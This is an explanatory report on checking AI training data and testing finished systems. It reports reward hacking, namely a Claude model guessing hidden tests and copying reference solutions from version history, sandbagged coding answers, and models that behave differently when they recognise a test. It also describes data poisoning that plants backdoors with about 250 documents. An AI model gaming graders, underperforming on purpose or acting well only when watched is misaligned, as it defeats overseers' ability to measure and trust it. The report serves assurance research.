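The forecast has an AUROC of 0.801, which means it ranks a bad case and a good one in the wrong order about one time in five. To approve or reject a dataset, an assessor also needs a cut-off. With the cut-off that Chen and colleagues chose, the method had a balanced accuracy of 69.7%, which is the average of the share of bad cases it flagged and the share of good cases it cleared.

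Many combinations of the two shares have that average. The table shows three of them for 1,000 cases, of which 220 would go wrong.

| Bad cases flagged | Good cases cleared | Cases approved | Approved cases that go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89.4% | 807 | 110 (13.6%) |
| 69.7% | 69.7% | 610 | 67 (10.9%) |
| 90% | 49.4% | 407 | 22 (5.4%) |

If the two shares are equal, approval lowers the risk from 22% to about 11%. The assessor would also reject 390 cases, of which 236 would have been acceptable. By Bayes' rule, approval multiplies the odds that a case is acceptable by 0.697/0.303, or 2.3. This measured ratio corresponds to the one that makes a data requirement strong or weak, and it is closer to the weak end.

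A stricter cut-off would catch more bad cases but would also reject many good ones. If the forecasts for good and bad cases follow two bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.801, a cut-off that flags 95% of bad cases would clear only about 33% of good ones. The assessor would approve roughly 265 of the 1,000 cases, and 11 of those (4%) would still go wrong.

These figures cover one type of failure at a time, but a dataset has to be acceptable on all sixteen. If the errors were independent and a dataset cleared on one type still had an 11% risk of causing that failure, a dataset cleared on every type would have only about a 16% chance of causing none of them. The real chance is probably much higher, because failures cluster in the same datasets, but calculating it would require results for whole datasets.

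Failures may also be much rarer in real fine-tuning than in a benchmark built to contain them. If only 2% of cases were failures and the method still classified 69.7% of failures and 69.7% of non-failures correctly, it would flag 311 cases in 1,000, and only 14 of these would be real failures. Such forecasts could help a developer decide which datasets to investigate first, but they are too weak to justify approving a dataset without testing the model trained on it.

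### Removing the examples responsible

A forecast would be more useful if it also helped developers repair the data. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking a model to remove bad examples from a labelled mixture, with and without the forecast's signals. The hardest examples to catch were coding answers in which an assistant had deliberately done poor work, probably because they look much like honest but mediocre answers. The model caught 2% of them without the signals and 21% with them.

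The team then filtered 1,000 real conversations that had already passed OpenAI's check on fine-tuning data, and the method removed 244 of them. On the multiple-choice questions, fine-tuning on the remaining conversations added less misalignment than fine-tuning on the full set in all four models, though only slightly less in one. For a small Qwen model, the average increase in bad answers fell from 2.05 to 0.92 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, it fell only from 1.28 to 1.17 points, and removing 244 conversations at random lowered it further, to 0.73.

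The benefit of filtering was not clear in open-ended behaviour. GPT-5.5 held 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns with each version of GPT-4.1 and rated how concerning that version's behaviour was from 1 to 10. The average was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on the unfiltered data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. The difference between the last two is too small to distinguish from chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that a tendency to pick bad answers on a questionnaire may not carry over to conversation. That would limit the forecasts as well as the filter, because the forecaster learned from the questionnaire results.

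### Using a model's internals

Some researchers look for signals that are not visible in the text. *From Data to Behavior* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) claims that neither leading models nor human annotators can effectively identify the signals behind unintended behaviour. It proposes estimating the effect of a whole dataset before training. The method averages the internal activity that the examples produce in the untrained model, then inserts this average while the model processes other inputs. If the model's answers become more biased or less safe, training on the dataset may have the same effect.

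This approach could in principle detect a pattern spread across thousands of examples, none of which looks suspicious alone. *From Data to Behavior* leaves identifying individual bad examples to later research. Bergen and colleagues (2026) also use internal activity to predict the effects of training a model on people's preferences between answers. Their tools include sparse autoencoders, networks that separate a model's activity into recurring patterns. All such methods need access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot use them on a model available only through a company's service. Outsiders therefore cannot use the averaging method on GPT-4.1, one of the five models in the final test by Chen and colleagues.

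Data attribution works in the opposite direction. It starts with something a trained model did and estimates which examples contributed to it. In the simplest version, let g be the direction in parameter space that most quickly makes a particular bad answer more likely, and let hᵢ be the direction in which training on example i moves the parameters. A small training step of size η on that example changes the log-probability of the bad answer by about

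η gᵀhᵢ

A positive value means the example pushed the model towards the answer. Influence functions, a more elaborate version, estimate how the final model would differ if one example had counted slightly more in training. Grosse and colleagues (2023) applied them to large language models.

Attribution can help developers find and remove a small group of harmful examples, but it is less useful when the effect is spread across many examples. Suppose that each of 10,000 examples raises the log-odds of a bad answer by 0.0003. Together they multiply the odds by about 20, yet deleting any hundred of them would barely change the odds. Attribution can explain a failed test and guide a repair, but it cannot replace testing, because someone must first train the model and notice the bad answer.

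### Reading what a model did during training

Reinforcement learning also produces transcripts of the model's own attempts at its tasks. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand of these transcripts from across much of the training process. An earlier model, Opus 4.7, summarised them and rated how surprising or concerning the behaviour in each summary was. Several researchers also read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

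Most notably, the new model mentioned graders and hidden tests more often than earlier ones had. In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, it speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. For example, it sometimes chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch. It also recovered reference solutions from places such as a project's version history, a problem Anthropic had seen in earlier models.

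The scale of the review mattered because a small sample can easily miss a rare problem. If one transcript in a thousand showed the problem, a person who read 100 at random would have about a 90% chance of seeing no case. They would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Automated summaries make such a search practical, but the summarising model may miss or misdescribe a problem. The summarising model here, Opus 4.7, was also the model whose business training had contributed to dishonesty, so people have good reason to check some of the original transcripts.

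These transcripts show what the model did, so reviewing them is closer to testing behaviour than to inspecting a dataset of examples to imitate. They still did not settle how the finished model would behave. Anthropic found less concerning behaviour overall in Opus 4.8 than in earlier models, and no sign that the speculation about graders had increased it. But another Claude model, reviewing a draft of the assessment, pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested for gaming the training process. Anthropic agreed that better measurements would have been desirable. Its analysis of the model's internals also suggested that Opus 4.8 sometimes reasoned about graders without writing it down, which a review of transcripts would miss.

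## Can an outsider check the data?

The readers in those studies had the training data, and Anthropic's staff could open any transcript. A regulator or auditor may have only the finished model and whatever its developer has published.

### What developers have to publish

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of their datasets, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). The summaries must cover twelve categories of information, including where the data came from, how the developer cleaned them, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted works.

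The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for general-purpose models, which companies can build into many different products. Providers must publish a summary of the training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

| | California's AB 2013 | EU public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Generative AI released since January 2022 | All general-purpose models, including open-source ones |
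| Format | Up to the developer | The Commission's template |
| Amount of data | A general range | One of three broad ranges for each type of data, such as text or images |
| Websites | Sources in general terms | The top 10% of domains by amount of content taken (less for small companies) |
| Enforcement | No agency named, but the state's attorney general can sue | The Commission's AI Office |
| Largest penalty | $2,500 per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

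Neither summary would let an assessor check a data-quality requirement. The EU template doesn't ask for the exact mix of sources, because the Commission wanted to protect trade secrets. Yet a 1% share of invented documents was enough to change how Tice and colleagues' models behaved. A developer who added such documents would have to report that they used synthetic data, but the summary would not show what the documents contained.

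The template is more useful for synthetic data, because providers must identify the models that generated it, and a model can pick up traits from the outputs of a closely related one. But the European Commission says the AI Office will supervise the summaries without checking whether a provider used particular content.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes what companies posted in California about their training data. OpenAI's short document lists broad categories, such as publicly available data and data from partners. Google's brief statement covers all its generative AI services and says that the datasets "may include" copyrighted material. Anthropic gave the most detail. Shen and colleagues found none of the three disclosures specific enough to protect anyone's data or to change how developers train their models.

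In Europe, the largest developers were slower. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major provider. They graded these on 242 measures of how clear, complete and usable they were. They report in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that four passed and that Apertus, an open Swiss model, got top marks. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. The grades show that small teams can comply, but they measure the summary rather than the dataset, so an honest summary of bad data could also get top marks.

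The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some went to companies that had not published a summary. If the answers about the data are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself by testing its behaviour.

### Three gaps in disclosure

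Shen and colleagues argue that disclosure rules have three weaknesses. The first, which they call a specification gap, is that the information a law requires often cannot serve the law's purpose. To show this, they distinguish five levels of access. The table applies these levels to a hiring system trained on a bank's records.

| Level | What an outsider gets | What they could find out |
|---|---|---|
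| 1a | A description of the data and how the provider processed them | Which years the provider says the records cover |
| 1b | A description of how the provider obtained the data | Whether the provider says it had permission to use the CVs |
| 2a | Yes-or-no answers about particular items | Whether a certain applicant's CV is in the data |
| 2b | Part of the data | Roughly what share of applicants are over 55, if the sample is random and large enough |
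| 2c | All the data | How many applicants over 55 there are for each type of job |

AB 2013 and the EU summary give outsiders only descriptions of the data, but they would need a large random sample or the full dataset to judge whether it is representative. Shen and colleagues say that existing policy often does not require this much access. This is true of public disclosure, but Article 74 of the AI Act gives national authorities full access to the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems where they need it for their work. An official could therefore count the older applicants in the bank's data, but a rejected applicant could not.

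Even with full access to the data, an outsider could not be sure how the system treats older applicants. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer can give more weight to under-represented people during training, so a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. These weights may appear only in the training code, which the disclosure rules do not cover.

The enforcement gap is the lack of any reliable way to make companies disclose or to catch false disclosures. Shen and colleagues compare AI summaries with American food labels. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration tested a random sample of products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later gave up such checks, and from 1998 to 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. California is even less equipped to check disclosures, because AB 2013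 has no auditing provisions and the state government has little AI expertise. Developers also have reason to say little, since admitting they used copyrighted books could lead to a lawsuit far more expensive than the penalty for a vague summary.

The third weakness is an impact gap, meaning that accurate disclosures may change nothing. Consumers may not understand them, or may have no alternative if every good model learned from the same websites. Companies can also word disclosures to protect themselves. When American law made sesame labelling compulsory, more products listed sesame, because companies were less likely to be punished for reporting too much than too little. Google's "may include" offers similar protection because it would be true of almost any dataset.

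Shen and colleagues rely largely on this analogy and a few early disclosures. They wrote before the AI Office had enforcement powers, and its requests in August suggest that the enforcement gap is narrower in Europe, as they expected. For assurance, their strongest argument is the one about specification, because a general description can't show that a dataset is representative, even with the threat of fines.

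### What a model reveals about its training data

A chemist can check a food label by measuring the vitamin C in the product. The nearest equivalent for a language model is membership inference, which looks for signs that the model was trained on a particular text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and it usually assigns higher probabilities to the words of a text from its training data than to those of a similar text it wasn't trained on. The tester therefore compares the model's probabilities for the two texts.

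This evidence is unreliable for ordinary text. A passage may be predictable to the model because it contains common phrases or because other documents quote it. Shen and colleagues cite a finding that language models can complete passages word for word without having trained on them. A model can also retain a text that nobody manages to extract.

Data owners can get better evidence by planting a marker, or canary, in their text before anyone collects it. Suppose a publisher adds a random 20-digit number to its web pages and keeps 999 other random numbers private. A model that was not trained on those pages has a one-in-a-thousand chance of assigning the published number a higher probability than all the private ones. If a model does not rank the published number first, the publisher has learned little, since the developer may have removed the number or the model may not have retained it.

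Completeness is harder to establish than inclusion. Let U be the set of examples that the developer used and R the set that it reported. Two questions matter:

precision = |R ∩ U| / |R|, the share of reported examples that the developer really used

recall = |R ∩ U| / |U|, the share of used examples that the developer reported

An outsider can check precision by drawing examples from R and testing the model for signs of each. Recall is harder to check because it requires examples from outside R, and only the developer knows what those might be. An outsider could guess an example that R omits, but even many failed guesses would not prove that the report is complete.

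Many data requirements depend on the developer disclosing all the data. A sample can support the claim that the data include applicants over 55, but the claim that they include no examples of cheating covers everything the developer used. A 1% share of such examples was enough to corrupt Khalifa and colleagues' models, so a developer who reported only the other 99% would have left out the examples that caused the problem.

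### Proof of training data

Researchers have proposed solving the recall problem by having developers keep a record that a verifier can test. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier of what data produced a model. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) has an early version. Combining the main proposals gives roughly these steps:

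1. Before training, the developer fixes the random seed in a way that the verifier can check later.
2. During training, the developer saves the settings, the batches of data in the order the model received them, and regular snapshots of the parameters.
3. The developer gives the verifier a hash of each item. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. The developer therefore cannot swap the data later without being caught.
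4. The verifier picks some stretches of training to check. A computer that both sides trust loads the snapshot from the start of each stretch, repeats the training on the recorded data and compares the result with the next snapshot.
5. The same computer checks the data requirement on a random selection of the recorded data.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a version in which the trusted computers have no outside connection and no permanent storage. The verifier learns whether the data met the requirement without seeing the data or the model.

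Choi and colleagues add a test that does not repeat the training. A model temporarily fits the examples it has just seen better than other examples, so a snapshot of the model should show this effect for the latest batches in the record. If the effect is missing, the developer probably did not train on those batches. The researchers' procedures caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including every attack then known from research on similar proofs.

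One limit of these schemes is that the verifier has to sample, because repeating all of the training would take about as much computation as the original run. If the record has 1,000 stretches and the developer hid bad data in one of them, a verifier who repeats ten stretches has a 1% chance of picking that one. Missing a single stretch could matter a great deal for fine-tuning, since Schreiber and Goldstein saw broad misalignment appear within 40 training steps.

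*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) warns that a developer could also train on private data before starting the record. The record therefore has to start from the model's random initial parameters, which is one reason to fix the seed in advance. A repeated run may differ slightly from the original because of how chips round numbers. The verifier has to tolerate these differences, and a dishonest developer might exploit that tolerance.

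Hashes identify only exact copies, so they can show that a particular file was in the record but will not match a translation or paraphrase of a banned document. Reinforcement learning is also harder to record, because the model generates much of its own data.

Even a perfect proof would establish only which data the developer used. An assessor would still have to judge whether they were good enough.

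### 250 documents among millions

Sampling works well for common faults. If an auditor checks 1,000 randomly chosen labels from the bank's records and finds 50 wrong, the error rate in the whole dataset is probably between 3.6% and 6.4%. The auditor would need about the same number of labels for the same precision if the dataset were a hundred times larger.

Rare faults are different, and data poisoning shows that they can matter. An attacker can use malicious training documents to plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many documents this takes, using models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant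 Number of Poison Samples*). About 250 documents were enough at every size, although earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data.

If a typical document has 1,000 tokens, the share of poisoned documents is easy to estimate.

| | Smallest dataset | Largest dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 6 billion | 260 billion |
| Documents, at 1,000 tokens each | 6 million | 260 million |
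| Share that 250 documents make up | 0.004% (1 in 24,000) | 0.0001% (about 1 in a million) |
| Documents to read for a 95% chance of seeing at least one | 71,000 | 3.1 million |

The last row comes from a simple formula. If the auditor reads a random share s of the documents, the chance of missing all 250 is

(1 − s)²⁵⁰

which falls to 5% when s is about 1.2%. The auditor therefore has to read 1.2% of the documents whatever the size of the dataset. For the largest one, at a minute per document, that would be about thirty years of full-time work. A sample of 10,000 documents would have only a 1% chance of including a poisoned one, and the reader might not recognise it.

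A percentage limit does not help either. A rule that allowed no more than 0.01% malicious documents would permit 26,000 of them in the largest dataset, about a hundred times as many as the attack needed.

Software can scan every document, as O'Brien and colleagues' filter did for biology. A filter that wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand would flag about 260,000 in the largest dataset. A developer could delete them all and lose only 0.1% of the data. If the filter also caught nine in ten poisoned documents, an attacker would have to insert about 2,500 to get 250 through. Filtering can therefore make poisoning harder, but an auditor checking for tampering would have to investigate the 260,000 flagged documents.

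The backdoor in the main experiments only made models produce gibberish, and the largest model was much smaller than leading commercial ones. The same number of poisoned documents might not be enough for a larger model or a more complex fault. However, Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data, so the problem is not limited to text collected from the web.

### The case for openness

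One way to find rare faults is to let many people look. If a thousand people each read a different random 3,100 documents from the largest dataset, together they would have a 95% chance of coming across a poisoned one. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) describes how researchers found child sexual abuse material in a widely used dataset behind an early image generator. The public knows about it only because outsiders could examine the dataset. Publishing data is a better remedy for faults like this than for a list of numbers that passes on a preference for wolves, because the images are recognisably harmful and the numbers are not.

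SMIRK's data are already public, and some developers of open language models publish their datasets too. Others have serious reasons not to:

- **Privacy.** Publishing the bank's hiring records would expose thousands of applicants. Removing their names might not be enough, because a list of former employers can identify someone.
- **Copyright.** A developer that published its training data could be distributing whole books without permission. It could use only text that it may legally share, but that might make the data less complete.
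- **Trade secrets.** In its lawsuit against California, xAI argued that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports.

xAI's objection is hard to apply to a summary as general as the ones its competitors have posted. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend AB 2013 while the case continues, though the law firm Jones Walker stresses that he did not rule on whether the law is constitutional. An appeals court heard the case in November, and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The argument carries more weight against publishing a complete dataset, which would let competitors copy years of work on selecting and mixing sources.

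Plan A, an ambitious proposal for openness by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, recommends that the United States and China agree to slow the development of advanced AI and make nearly all research public, including code and algorithms. The models' parameters would remain secret so that nobody could steal and run the models. Some of the training data would become public, but a significant part would stay inside the data centres, where nobody could read it directly.

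Plan A would guard against omissions better than a public dataset could. Both governments would monitor the data centres and make sure companies logged their activities, so a developer could not easily train on data missing from the log. Members of the public could also pay to run experiments on partly trained models. But Plan A depends on an international agreement that does not exist.

Plan A acknowledges that publishing methods would let secret projects copy them. Its very rough estimate is that two-thirds of algorithmic progress would leak under its preferred version, compared with about 14% if researchers worked in a sealed site. It still favors openness because it treats bad regulation as a bigger concern than secret projects. Séb Krier objected that an elite would decide which research to allow. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the evidence for banning a training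 method would be public, so anyone could check the regulators' work.

### Confidential audits

A confidential audit avoids most of the objections to publishing the data. The auditor examines the data on the developer's premises or on a secure computer, and publishes only the findings. American courts have already ordered similar inspections. Shen and colleagues describe a ruling that let copyright owners inspect a developer's training data. They warn that an inspector who searches only for exact phrases could miss paraphrases and translations, so access is of limited use without expertise.

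An audit can also fail if the developer controls what the auditor sees. If the bank's provider selected the sample, it could leave out the worst records, so the auditor has to select it. The auditor also needs to know that the model was trained on those files. Practitioners told Wang, Groth and colleagues that a dataset's history was hard to reconstruct, so a provider might hand over the wrong version by mistake. Saving a hash of the training files when training starts would take almost no effort and would prevent that mistake. The hash would not reveal a second set of files that the provider had kept to itself. To detect those, the auditor would need a record of the whole training run.

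## Does testing the finished system give better assurance?

An outsider who cannot check how a developer trained a system may still be able to run the finished system and count its failures. This measures the system's behaviour directly, rather than inferring it from the data. It can also distinguish between models that were trained on the same dataset but behave differently, which no check on that dataset can do. The main difficulty is that acceptable systems fail rarely, and showing that failures are rare enough takes a great many tests.

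### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a hospital will use a program that reads scans only if it makes a dangerous mistake on fewer than 1 scan in 10,000. If the program fails on each scan with probability p, independently of the others, it gets through n scans without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The hospital can choose n so that a program that fails exactly 1 time in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of getting through:

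n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000

If the program passes about 30,000 tests without a failure, the hospital can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. As a rule of thumb, the number of tests needed is three divided by the failure rate being claimed. If the program fails one test, the hospital needs about 47,400 tests in total to make the same claim.

Running the tests takes little time for a program that only processes images. SMIRK took at most 0.05 seconds per image, so it could process 30,000 within 25 minutes. Most of the effort goes into collecting and labelling suitable images.

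Systems that act in the real world take much longer to test. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* applies the same formula to driverless cars. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. In this best case, a hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If the fleet killed people at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths. Injuries are far more common, so a few million miles could be enough to show that they are no more frequent than with human drivers.

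The calculation also assumes that neither the cars nor the way people use them changes during the test. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who considers Kalra and Paddock's conclusion correct if accident-free driving is the only evidence of safety. Other evidence could reduce the testing needed, which is the best reason to examine data as well as tests.

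For aircraft, testing alone cannot give enough assurance. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight-control system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers running a single copy would wait more than 1.1 million years, on average, to see one failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years.

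Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive an input and that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system with the same target handled one input a day, and each test took a tenth of a second, testing time would fall to 1.32 years. A program that gives each patient one risk score is closer to this case than to flight control. But those tests would require more than 400 million inputs, and no hospital has that many independent patients.

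Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why a clean record supports only modest claims. If an observer knows nothing else about a program, and it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program with 1,000 failure-free hours therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000.

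Developers can fix each failure and keep testing, but the returns diminish because the most frequent faults show up first. In a command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, but this 3.6-fold improvement took nearly twelve times as much total testing. They also warn that a fix can introduce a new fault. This risk is greater with a learned model, because developers often repair it by retraining, which can change every parameter. After retraining, tests that the old version passed are weak evidence about the new version.

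Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. Suppose a developer submits twenty versions, each with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, and each is tested on 30,000 new cases. Each version has a 5% chance of passing without a failure, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

### Tests also depend on data quality

The figure of 30,000 holds only if the tests are independent and representative. Suppose the 30,000 images for a pedestrian detector are frames from 300 drives, and the detector gets either all the frames from a drive right or all of them wrong. The team then has only 300 independent tests, enough to support a claim of about 1 failure in 100.

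A test set can also have the wrong mix of conditions. Suppose a detector fails on 1 image in 20,000 by day and 1 in 1,000 at night. If 1% of the test images were taken at night, its expected failure rate in the test is about 0.6 in 10,000, comfortably within the hospital's limit. If drivers use it at night 20% of the time, its real rate is 2.4 in 10,000. The test set might therefore satisfy a requirement to include night images and still underestimate the failure rate.

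Wrong labels are a problem even when the mix is right. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a component that recognises stop signs. Its developers must show with 99.99% confidence that it misses at most 0.2% of them. In a test of 100,000 images, the component has to miss fewer than 149 signs if every label is correct, but fewer than 64 if 0.1% of the labels are wrong.

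The limit falls so far because Kläs and colleagues assume the worst, that every wrong label hides a dangerous mistake. Let e be the share of wrong labels. Then

true failure rate ≤ failure rate measured against the labels + e

So if e is larger than the permitted failure rate, no number of tests can show that the system is acceptable. The hospital could not establish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 using scans of which 1 in 1,000 were mislabelled. Rechecking the scans on which the program seemed to fail would not solve this, because when the program's wrong answer matches a wrong label, the test counts it as a success.

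Error rates of this size are common. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in 2021 that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, on average, across ten widely used test sets for images, text and sound. Such sets can still show when one model is much better than another, but they cannot support a claim about rare failures until someone corrects the labels.

### Two coding benchmarks

Even popular tests with professional maintainers can be badly flawed. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs in open-source software. A model tries to fix each bug, and automatic checks test whether the fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. In at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark), the checks rejected correct solutions.

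A second fault raised scores instead of lowering them. Many developers train on the same open-source projects, and every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix for at least some problems. A model could therefore pass by recalling that fix, or fail because its correct code differed from it.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Some required a model to use exactly the same names for parts of the program as the original programmer had. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis had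 already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

OpenAI points out that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. If a coding test's checks reject correct programs, a model looks less capable than it is, and its developer may apply weaker safeguards than it needs. If the model has memorised the answers, it looks more capable than it is, and a buyer may trust it with work it cannot do. An assessor would ideally measure memorisation by searching the training data for the test problems, so testing does not remove the need for access to that data.

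### Models that recognise a test

A language model might change its behaviour when it is being tested, which a pedestrian detector cannot do. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave transcripts from tests and from real use to language models. The best model told them apart with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing.

Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does, but the possible effect is large. Suppose a model really fails with probability p, recognises a share r of its tests, and always behaves well when it does. Testers will then see a failure rate of

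(1 − r)p

If r is 90%, a model that fails 1 time in 1,000 in use will appear to fail 1 time in 10,000 in testing. If r is 100%, good and bad models produce the same test results, so more testing does not help distinguish them.

Testers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by using real requests instead of invented ones. They can't easily measure how well this works, because a model may recognise a test without any mention of it in its output. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes seems to have reasoned about graders without writing it down.

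### What behaviour can reveal about new conditions

Even if a system treats tests exactly like real use, people may not be able to predict what it will do in conditions they have not tested. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) analyse this limit mathematically in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that a system has an internal model of how its actions affect the world, and that it chooses whichever action this model rates best. They also assume that the model is exactly right in the setting where people observe the system.

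One of Bellot and colleagues' examples is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, whose success also depends on the patient's blood pressure. They write down two internal models that agree completely about ordinary patients, including how often each treatment succeeds at each level of blood pressure. The models disagree about patients who take a second drug that fixes blood pressure at a healthy level. The table gives the success rates that follow from the models' equations.

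| | Treatment A succeeds | Treatment B succeeds | The system chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, under either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| Patients on the second drug, under one model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Patients on the second drug, under the other | 80% | 40% | A |

Observers could watch the system treat a billion ordinary patients without learning which choice it would make for patients on the second drug, because patients with naturally healthy blood pressure may differ in other ways, such as fitness, from those who need a drug to make it healthy.

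Observation can settle the question in some cases. When the system knows nothing else about the patient, Bellot and colleagues' theorem implies that observers can rule out treatment A exactly when

P(healthy pressure and success, given B) + P(healthy pressure and failure, given A) > 1

In the example, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so prediction is not possible. If most patients already had healthy blood pressure, the two probabilities might be 0.8 and 0.5, which sum to 1.3, and prediction would be possible. Prediction is therefore possible when the new condition was already common during testing and one action did clearly better under it.

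Real systems are not perfectly consistent decision-makers, and Bellot and colleagues also derive results under weaker assumptions. Inspecting the data has the same limit as testing, because a training set drawn from the same ordinary patients would contain the same proportions and leave the same two possibilities open. The direct remedy is to test the system on patients who take the second drug, but this depends on someone thinking to do so.

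### Writing requirements as test datasets

McGregor and Hostetler (2023), in *Data-Centric Governance*, propose turning goals such as fairness into evaluation datasets that the system has to pass, with automatic scoring. This falls between checking data and testing behaviour, because people still have to decide which conditions and groups the data must cover, but the system passes or fails on how it behaves.

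McGregor and Hostetler illustrate the approach with two invented companies that both promise fairness across demographic groups. One checks only that its system does not use sensitive attributes as inputs, so it misses that users' location, which the system does use, is correlated with those attributes. The other defines fairness as statistically equivalent error rates and measures them on data divided by group, so it would detect unequal error rates whatever their cause.

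The definition also needs a minimum sample size. With 200 people in each group, error rates of 5% and 8% would not differ significantly, and a careless assessor might call them equivalent. A better requirement would state the largest acceptable difference and require enough people in the test to rule out a larger one.

Like Hawkins and colleagues, McGregor and Hostetler want to hide the evaluation data from the engineers, and they would also control the release of scores. This conflicts with the case for open data, since publishing the test data lets developers train on the answers. An independent body could hold the test data. McGregor and Hostetler compare such a body to Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that has tested electrical products since 1894.

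They also describe a "data paradox". The most representative test data come from a system in use, but nobody should put the system into use before testing it. They propose starting small. A company that plans to sell in 30 countries but has data from only one would launch there, run pilot programmes in the other 29, and expand as it gathered data. It would repeat the tests after every change to the system and turn each accident into a new test.

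Testing the finished system against a dataset would help with failures that people already know about and would show the effect of retraining. McGregor and Hostetler illustrate these benefits by describing companies with contrasting fortunes, but they do not measure them. The approach also has the same limits as other testing. A dataset with 10,000 cases cannot establish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and it covers only conditions that someone chose to include.

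### How many tests is good data worth?

If testing alone takes too long, evidence about the training data could provide a head start. Bayes' rule shows how much. Suppose a system fails either 1 time in 10,000, which is acceptable, or 1 time in 1,000, which is not. Each successful test is slightly more likely with the better system, so it multiplies the odds in favour of that system by

0.9999 / 0.999 ≈ 1.0009

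An assessor who wants the chance of the worse case to be at most 5% needs odds of 95 to 5, or 19. If the odds before testing are O, the number of failure-free tests required is

n = ln(19 / O) / ln(0.9999 / 0.999)

From even odds, O is 1 and n is about 3,270. If evidence about the data justifies 90% confidence in the better case before testing, O is 9 and n is about 830, which saves about 2,440 tests.

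The table also covers other starting points. The 70% column represents an assessor who starts at even odds and then learns that the dataset passed a check as accurate as Chen and colleagues' forecasts. Those forecasts multiplied the odds by about 2.3. The second row uses 1 failure in 5,000 as the worse case.

| Failure rate in the worse case | Tests needed from 10% confidence | From 50% | From 70% | From 90% |
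|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,710 | 3,270 | 2,340 | 830 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 51,400 | 29,400 | 21,100 | 7,470 |

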